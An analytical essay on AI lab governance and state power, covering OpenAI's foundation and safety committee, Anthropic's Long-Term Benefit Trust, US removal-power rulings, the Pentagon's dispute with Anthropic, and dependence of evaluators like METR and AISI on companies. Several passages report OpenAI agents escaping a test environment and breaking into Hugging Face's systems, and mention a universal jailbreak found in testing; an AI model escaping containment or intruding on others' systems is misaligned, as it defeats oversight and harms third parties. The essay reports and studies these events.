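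In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which kept a 26% stake in the business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. A tax filing valued the foundation's interests at $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share* (2026). That makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave away about $41 million in 2025 and approved another $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

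The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have fought the restructuring. They let it go ahead after OpenAI accepted 20 conditions, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) describes as a substantial improvement on the company's first plan. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. In decisions about safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure advanced AI benefits everyone. A committee of the Foundation's board reviews these decisions and can stop a model's release.

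The committee has used its power. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk that it had formally requested delays to two releases and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, finds this encouraging but notes that OpenAI has not said when or why the delays happened.

The Foundation and the company have almost the same board. The conditions required a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, and in September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year, notes that nine of the 11 directors still serve both organisations. A Foundation director may therefore have to ask whether he or she made a mistake as a company director.

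The safety committee also lacks its own source of information, which weakens its power to stop a release because it may learn of a problem too late. Its members are part-time, and as of September Not For Private Gain could find no sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about this at the time.

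The Foundation's powers may also not last. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the right to appoint directors and the safety committee's powers would survive. The conditions carry more weight than a company promise because attorneys general can enforce them, but attorneys general are elected and have many other charities to oversee.

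### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, separates control from wealth. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has one special share, Class T, which pays nothing but gives the trustees the right to elect and remove most of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it wanted directors to balance profit against the public interest when their decisions could affect people far beyond the company.

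There are five places for trustees, one of them empty in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four current trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
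- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, and their colleagues can reappoint them any number of times, so a trustee who displeases the others could lose the seat within months. A central banker with a 14-year term has much more job security. The trustees must also notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

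Control of the company is divided between the trust and the seven founders:

| Who votes | What they control |
|---|---|
| The trust, through its Class T share | Four of the seven directors, one of them subject to a further approval |
| The founders, through a single Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
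| Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Almost nothing, though they own large stakes |

The trust's known actions are appointments. It put Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, on the board, and in April 2026 it added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. But it was slow to use its full power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted in early October that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, and the trustees could have secured that majority at any time by filling the seat.

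The trust has no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management, as the share prospectus explicitly states (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The trustees can advise managers and replace directors, but unlike OpenAI's safety committee, they can't block a model by themselves.

It is harder to establish who can change the trust's rules. Originally, a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's legal designers called this a failsafe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, treats it as a reason to doubt that the trust had any real power. The designers also gave the company and long-standing shareholders the right to enforce the trust's terms.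 The public, which the trust is supposed to benefit, has no attorney general acting for it, unlike with the OpenAI Foundation.

The trust agreement was still private in early October 2026. After reading the prospectus later that month, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees agree. The trust is therefore much better protected against outside investors than against the people who run the company. The trust's position should strengthen as the founders leave, because their special share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them remaining. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks its members know more about good governance than about AI safety.

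### Do these structures change what the companies do?

Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Google is an ordinary company, while the other two have spent years designing alternatives. Lévesque concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. They do so because frontier AI companies need tens of billions of dollars a year and have to keep investors willing to provide it, whatever their charters require.

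The companies argue that their structures exist to resist this pressure. Anthropic's founders hold a voting majority because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a draft prospectus quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The draft warned investors that decisions might conflict with their financial interests, and gave examples such as limiting access to the Mythos model and choosing not to build image and video generators so that more compute could go to research and safety. OpenAI's leaders promised that the restructuring would create one of the best-funded charities in the world.

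These examples, and the two releases that OpenAI's committee delayed, count against the strongest version of Lévesque's claim but don't prove the opposite. Concentrating scarce compute on a few products may also be good business, and nobody has published what the delays cost OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees are not known to have used their votes to stop something the founders wanted to do. Until that happens, outsiders can't separate the effect of the trust from that of founders who already care about safety.

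### When the endowment is the company

The OpenAI Foundation has a conflict that Wellcome and the Howard Hughes institute no longer have. Almost all its known wealth depends on the value of the company it is supposed to restrain. If stopping a dangerous model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the Foundation would lose more than $8 billion, about eight times what it approved in grants in the eight months to December 2026. This could affect even directors who aren't greedy, because they could sincerely believe that the money would have paid for cures. Medical research is one of the Foundation's three priority programmes.

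Since 1969, American law has generally barred a private foundation and its insiders from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares. A private foundation must also pay out about 5% of its assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for a fund of $167 billion. The OpenAI Foundation has no minimum payout, according to Mentat's *A $130B nonprofit that gave away $7.5M*, and the limit on shareholdings doesn't cover it either.

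Older foundations escaped this conflict by selling their shares. The Wellcome Trust owned its drug company outright until 1986, then sold its shares in stages, with the last large block going to the company's rival Glaxo in 1995. When Californian health insurers became for-profit companies in the 1990s, the state required them to set aside the value of their charitable assets permanently. One of the resulting charities, the California HealthCare Foundation, started with a very large holding in the insurer WellPoint and gradually sold it. These foundations became financially independent of the companies but gave up the power to direct them.

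Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. Its wealth has also made it an important funder of science, including Gefion, a supercomputer for AI research. In October 2025, after the company's share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, the foundation pushed for a new board, and the chair and six other directors left. This showed that a foundation with voting control can replace a board within weeks, but the foundation did it to make the company compete harder. The same kind of owner might not act as quickly to slow a profitable company down.

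Anthropic's trust avoids the conflict because its share pays nothing. A designer could combine this with the older remedy by giving a trust voting rights with no financial return and a separate endowment invested in other companies. OpenAI's Foundation could move partway towards this by selling some of its ordinary shares. Its power over directors comes from a special class of stock, so the sale might not weaken its control. Selling $1 billion of shares, about 0.6% of its holdings, and investing the proceeds in other companies would provide $40 million a year for independent staff for the safety committee, and that income would not depend on OpenAI's next release.

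## What can a government lawfully do to an institution that refuses it?

An endowment lets an institution turn down a government's money, but not disobey a lawful order. A government may be able to dismiss the people in charge, cut a private institution off from government business, stop it from releasing a model, or force it to supply one. The Trump administration has used or threatened all of these powers since 2025, and the courts have begun to rule on them.

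### Dismissing the people in charge

For 90 years Congress could protect the heads of independent agencies by letting the president remove them only for cause. That power rested on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled that Franklin Roosevelt had wrongly dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging misconduct. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

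In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided six to three on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president alone, who can answer to voters for it only if free to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The majority held that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, so its commissioners are the president's subordinates. It also relied on the debates of 1789, when the first Congress accepted that presidents could remove the heads of the new government departments.

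Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials and that the founders disagreed about it. Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She called the ruling "a half-baked theory of executive power", according to the ABA Journal, and warned that other protections would lose their force. A law can reserve seats on a commission for the opposition party, but a president can now dismiss the members who hold them. *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, notes that many commissions already have only one or two members, all from one party.

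Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried that Congress might not have given these agencies such large powers to make rules and judge cases if it had known that a president would control them.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court let Lisa Cook remain a Federal Reserve governor while she contests her dismissal. They held that judges can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, and that "cause" must meet "a substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. The president must also explain the evidence and give the governor a way to reply and a deadline for doing so, which Trump had not done. The Court did not decide whether the mortgage allegations against Cook would justify removing her.

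The majority based the Fed's exception on history, treating the Fed as the successor to two national banks that Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Those banks influenced the money supply and were not under the president's full control. Justice Clarence Thomas would have applied *Slaughter* to the Fed as well. Justices Samuel Alito, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett objected mainly that the Court had settled too much at an early stage, and Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. She has a point, because the Fed also writes binding rules for banks and penalises those that break them, and these powers count as executive at the FTC.

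### Could an AI body's director have the same protection?

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for similar precedents from the founding era when it considers other officials. An American AI regulator that licensed models or fined developers would almost certainly lack such a precedent, because its work would resemble the FTC's and the first Congresses created no agency of that kind. Federal inspection of steamboat boilers, perhaps the nearest early parallel, began only in 1838. The regulator's head would therefore serve at the president's pleasure, even if the statute creating the agency said otherwise.

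An institute that only tests models and publishes its findings has a better chance. The *Slaughter* opinion leaves room for offices that exercise no executive power, and cites an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress legislate. It adds that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work.

An AI testing office could be modeled on the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. A testing office like this would be outside the president's control but would depend on Congress, which could close it by ending its funding. Congress did this in 1995 to its own Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for more than 20 years.

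The testing office would also have little power over companies. It couldn't fine a developer or block a release. Even a right to demand unreleased models might count as executive power, because the Court held that an agency exercises that power when it enforces a mandate from Congress against private parties. American designers can probably give an AI body either strong powers over companies or a director whom the president can't dismiss, but not both.

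In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, a day after it released a report questioning some uses of copyrighted work to train AI. The office is part of the Library of Congress, and who may dismiss its head is disputed. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has allowed Perlmutter to keep working during her lawsuit without ruling on who is right.

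At a contractor-run centre, like the testing laboratory that the Federation of American Scientists proposes, a private employer would appoint the director, so the president would have no office-holder to dismiss. But the Commerce Department could decline to renew the contract.

Congress has some substitutes for protecting commissioners from being fired. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several, including Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to withdraw a safety finding, a president would have to replace several members to get a finding withdrawn. But a minimum number of members can also leave an agency unable to act. When Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board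 in January 2025, the board had too few members left to decide cases.

British ministers can often force out the head of a public body without formally dismissing them. In January 2025 they pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, because they wanted the regulator to do more for economic growth. AISI has even less protection, since it is part of a government department and no statute establishes it. Ministers could replace its leaders or close it without a vote in Parliament.

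### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A president can't dismiss the head of a private company, but the government can stop buying from the company and tell others to do the same. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has tested the limits of these measures. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

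American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

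On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later observed that these threats were inconsistent, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

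Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon then made formal designations under two laws. Challenges under one of them go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

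The government first argues that Congress and elected officials set the limits on lawful military action, and that a supplier that adds its own limits on a weapon or tool gains a say over operations without answering to voters. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by a think tank allied with Trump, says the armed forces face operational uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that the main issue was trust. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she pointed to a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had needed to act quickly.

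A commander needs to know before an operation whether a system will refuse an instruction. That is a good argument for choosing another supplier, but a much weaker one for stopping a defence contractor from using Claude in an office that does no military work. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the Pentagon could simply have stopped buying from the company, and that Congress requires agencies to consider milder measures like this first.

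On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every point. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's only justification was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was meant to explain. The memo relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after delivery, which the government later conceded was false. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the same restrictions were in force. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

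In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by contrast, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation, which excludes Claude from the department's supply chain. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority found enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which openly states its limits and sticks to them is not the kind of supply-chain risk that Congress had in mind.

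The rulings are partly compatible because they concern separate designations under separate laws. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government stressed this difference after losing in California. But the courts disagree about the Constitution, since the D.C. Circuit also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Its judges had refused to suspend the designation in April, when they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

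On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's words described a narrower kind of threat. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

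Private legal status can give a public-interest body rights against the government. Anthropic could accuse the government of violating its freedom of speech, whereas a federal laboratory can't claim First Amendment rights against the government it belongs to. European law is more flexible. The European Court of Human Rights let the Austrian public broadcaster ORF bring a free-speech case against Austria because the broadcaster was independent enough to count as non-governmental.

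Anthropic also had enough private revenue to survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. A laboratory that depended on defence contracts could have the same rights but not be able to afford to use them.

The two restrictions also gave Anthropic no practical control. They existed only in a contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon was using Claude. A public body that gives a military a copy of its model would have the same difficulty. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly found that ownership gave it little control over a bomb that soldiers were guarding.

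### Stopping a model's release

Export controls let a government stop a company from sending sensitive goods, software or knowledge abroad without a licence. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, three days after the company launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. The models became available again on 1 July.

The withdrawal came soon after a presidential order called for a gentler system, a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it created no licensing requirement. But OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis from October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result is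 licensing in practice.

That conclusion is plausible, because a company deciding whether to volunteer knows what happened to Anthropic. But it rests on two cases, and the government reversed the withdrawal within three weeks. The security question was also real, since Anthropic itself had held back Mythos, a model of the same class, in April.

Under an open licensing system, developers would at least know what standard they had to meet and how to appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials are checking for dangerous capabilities or favouring companies they like. Export control law also exempts most decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

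A public laboratory that trained a frontier model in the United States would face the same controls. A foreign institute that depends on American companies would too, since an order of this kind could restrict what OpenAI or Anthropic may share with AISI. Publishing a model's weights partly protects it, because American export rules generally exempt software that anyone can already download, but the exemption applies only after release.

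The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a comparable power. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that breaks the rules, and the company can challenge the order in the EU's courts. This power is considerable, but the developer knows which law it has to satisfy.

### Forcing an institution to supply its technology

A government can use export controls to keep a model from people abroad, and compulsory production powers to obtain the model for itself. The main American example of such production powers is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept government contracts for national defence and complete them before other work. In 2020 Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators for Covid patients.

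Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has ruled on whether the Act could have forced the company to supply Claude without restrictions. An order to put the Pentagon ahead of other customers would be close to the Act's ordinary use. An order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks would go further, because it would require Anthropic to make a product it had chosen not to make.

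The Act also lets the government demand information. In 2023 President Biden used this power to require developers to report very large training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. An oversight body that gets its information through such an order could lose access whenever a president revokes it, whereas only Congress could repeal a reporting duty set by statute.

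The law limits what a US president can take. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three because Congress had not authorised the seizure. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. These protections help less with model weights than with steel mills, because a military that has copied a model may keep using it secretly after the owner wins in court.

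In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations to requisition property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage, Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days. The EU's powers are narrower. Under its 2023 Chips Act, the Commission can make certain subsidised chip factories prioritise particular orders in a supply crisis. A European laboratory that accepted public money could face a similar condition.

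### Which legal forms could resist?

A founder can't exempt an institution from every emergency law, but the choice of legal form determines how many people have to agree before a government can take control.

| Legal form | Who can replace its leaders | Who can abolish it or rewrite its rules |
|---|---|---|
| US regulator | The president | Congress |
| US nonprofit with a congressional charter | Depends on the charter and on whether it exercises executive power | Congress |
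| Treaty organisation | Member states, under its own rules | Member states, usually by a large majority or unanimously |
| Body with an EU treaty guarantee | National or EU authorities, under the supervision of the EU's Court of Justice | All EU member states |
| UK statutory body | Usually ministers, on the grounds in the statute | Parliament, by a simple majority |

A nonprofit with a congressional charter has a public purpose but stands outside the normal departments. This compromise looks promising but is risky, as the US Institute of Peace shows. Congress created the institute in 1984 as an independent nonprofit to study conflicts and help end them. The president appointed most of its board members with the Senate's consent, and the law limited the grounds for removing them.

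In March 2025 Trump dismissed the appointed members anyway. Those who remained, including the secretaries of state and defence, replaced the institute's president, George Moose. Officials then entered the building with police help, dismissed nearly all the staff and transferred the headquarters to the government. In May a federal judge, Beryl Howell, ruled the takeover unlawful because the institute exercised no executive power. In June an appeals court suspended her ruling, concluding that the institute's work abroad probably did involve executive power, and by December the administration had put Trump's name on the building.

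The *Slaughter* opinion recognises that some chartered bodies have no government power, and gives the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples. Both choose their own leaders. In a 1995 case about the railway company Amtrak, the Supreme Court treated a corporation as part of the government because Congress had created it for public goals and the government kept the permanent power to appoint most of its board. A chartered AI laboratory would therefore be safer from government control if its trustees chose their successors and it had its own income. But if it also tested foreign models for the State Department, it might again look like the Institute of Peace.

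Organisations created by treaty are harder for one government to control. Their immunities typically prevent the host country from searching their buildings, seizing their files or taxing them, though the details depend on the agreement. In the United States, a president can use an executive order to withdraw immunities granted under a 1945 law, so a laboratory created by treaty would be safer in another country or with its immunities written into the treaty itself.

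A powerful member can still organise a majority to remove an institution's head. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and threatened to withhold its contributions. The members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstaining. An international tribunal later found the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the post. An international AI inspectorate with one dominant funder would face the same risk.

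Immunities also don't oblige anyone to supply an organisation. After Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court, which later decided to replace its Microsoft office software. An AI laboratory in Geneva would find Nvidia chips much harder to replace than email.

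An EU treaty guarantee has stopped a national government from removing a central bank governor. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption authority barred the governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office during a bribery investigation. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the ban a year later because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct.

The Court was less useful to Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri. EU law requires these officials to be independent, but Hungary abolished Jóri's office at the end of 2011 and created a new one under someone else. The Court ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, a few months before Jóri's original term would have ended. An AI institute would need a quicker remedy, such as an order keeping its head in place during the case. It would also struggle to get its own treaty guarantee, since every member state would have to agree.

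A UK statutory body has no protection against a determined majority in Parliament, but having to pass a law slows ministers down. Ministers announced in August 2010 that they would abolish the Audit Commission, which checked local councils' accounts, but it survived until March 2015. An AI institute could use that time to publish its findings and move its staff elsewhere, if ministers did not cut its budget first.

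Statutes can also make interference more visible. Since 1998 the Treasury has had a reserve power to direct the Bank of England on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances. Any such order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used the power. A similar clause for an AI institute would let ministers override the institute in an emergency, but they would have to defend the decision in Parliament.

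## How do AI companies gain influence over the bodies meant to check them?

A body that tests frontier AI depends on AI companies for models, computing power, skilled staff and technical information. Companies can't give it orders as a government can, but being able to grant or refuse these things gives them influence even if they never ask for a favour.

### Dependence is not yet capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, gives the classic explanation of why regulation favors the regulated industry. Suppose a rule costs 100 million consumers $1 each and earns five companies $20 million each. The totals are equal, but few consumers will spend an afternoon fighting over a dollar, while $20 million is enough for a company to pay for lobbyists and lawyers. Stigler concluded that industries generally get the regulation they want, including rules that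 keep out competitors. In the early 1930s, for example, American states tended to set stricter truck weight limits where trucks competed more directly with railways.

This theory predicts too much. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and road haulage in 1980, although most of the established companies objected.

In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that scholars often diagnose capture on thin evidence. They want anyone alleging capture to explain what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. They also want evidence that the industry intended this shift and did something that could plausibly have caused it. But intent is hard to prove, and an industry can influence regulators without intending to. In the same book, the law professor James Kwak describes regulators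 who adopt an industry's outlook because they have similar educations to the people in it and share their friends and jargon. AI testers are exposed to this influence because many of them used to work with the people whose models they test.

The history of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, shows how hard it is to prove that companies influenced a public institution. In June 2025 the Commerce Department gave CAISI its current name, replacing "US AI Safety Institute", and added the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. American AI companies had reason to welcome the new task, but a president who already disliked such regulation had just taken office, so the change doesn't show that companies caused it.

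### Access on the company's terms

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. It has no general legal right to inspect a company, so its agreements show how much an evaluator can get by negotiation.

METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes these tests as informal pilots or research collaborations rather than audits. Some later agreements required METR to submit its reports to companies for approval.

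The terms improved in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. None could veto the joint public report, but each could withdraw silently at any time before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also redact this information, and METR noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

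METR is unusually open about the effect of these terms. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good relations with companies influenced the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Omitting weak claims is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss because legislators and customers want to know which company is more careful, and the fear of coming last might make companies improve.

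Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewing internal data to study whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the team found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

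METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers. The report discloses this and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that much is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the report's estimate.

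Access was narrower when METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR staff and a contractor worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and looked mostly at one week of events, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR now wants outside investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports.

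These constraints haven't stopped METR from criticising companies. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about risk. In November it reviewed a newer Anthropic report and agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But unlike Anthropic, METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

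AISI has also published findings unfavorable to a company. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the model's safeguards on many kinds of request. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) cites this as evidence that outside testing already happens. It is also evidence against the view that companies have simply captured their testers, though neither AISI nor METR could compel a company to give it access next time.

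AISI's parent department also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, which gives its ministers a reason to dislike test results that embarrass those companies. In July 2025 the department signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered possible investment in data centres, the use of AI in public services and closer work with AISI.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also need a company's employees to speak to them freely. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

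OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In a joint letter, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

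Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something he shouldn't. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the researchers shared and which rule OpenAI thinks they broke. The dismissals didn't prevent METR from publishing its report on the incident, which had already come out in late August.

The three researchers fear that OpenAI's communications about their dismissal have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety, which could affect the next investigation. Legal protection for employees who speak up is limited. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, but it doesn't cover conversations with a private evaluator like METR.

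### Computing, pay and careers

METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. But it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from these companies. Tokens are the units of text by which companies charge for the use of their models. If a company stopped providing free tokens, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer tests.

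AISI has priority access to Britain's public supercomputers, which lets it study open-weight models without a developer's help. But closed models usually run on their developers' own servers or those of a cloud partner, so AISI still depends on developers for access to them.

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI behave as intended. Amazon's cloud business offered the project up to £5 million in computing credits in 2025, and OpenAI contributed £5.6 million in 2026. These contributions support outside researchers, not the institute's tests of companies' models. But officials who want the fund to grow have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models the institute tests.

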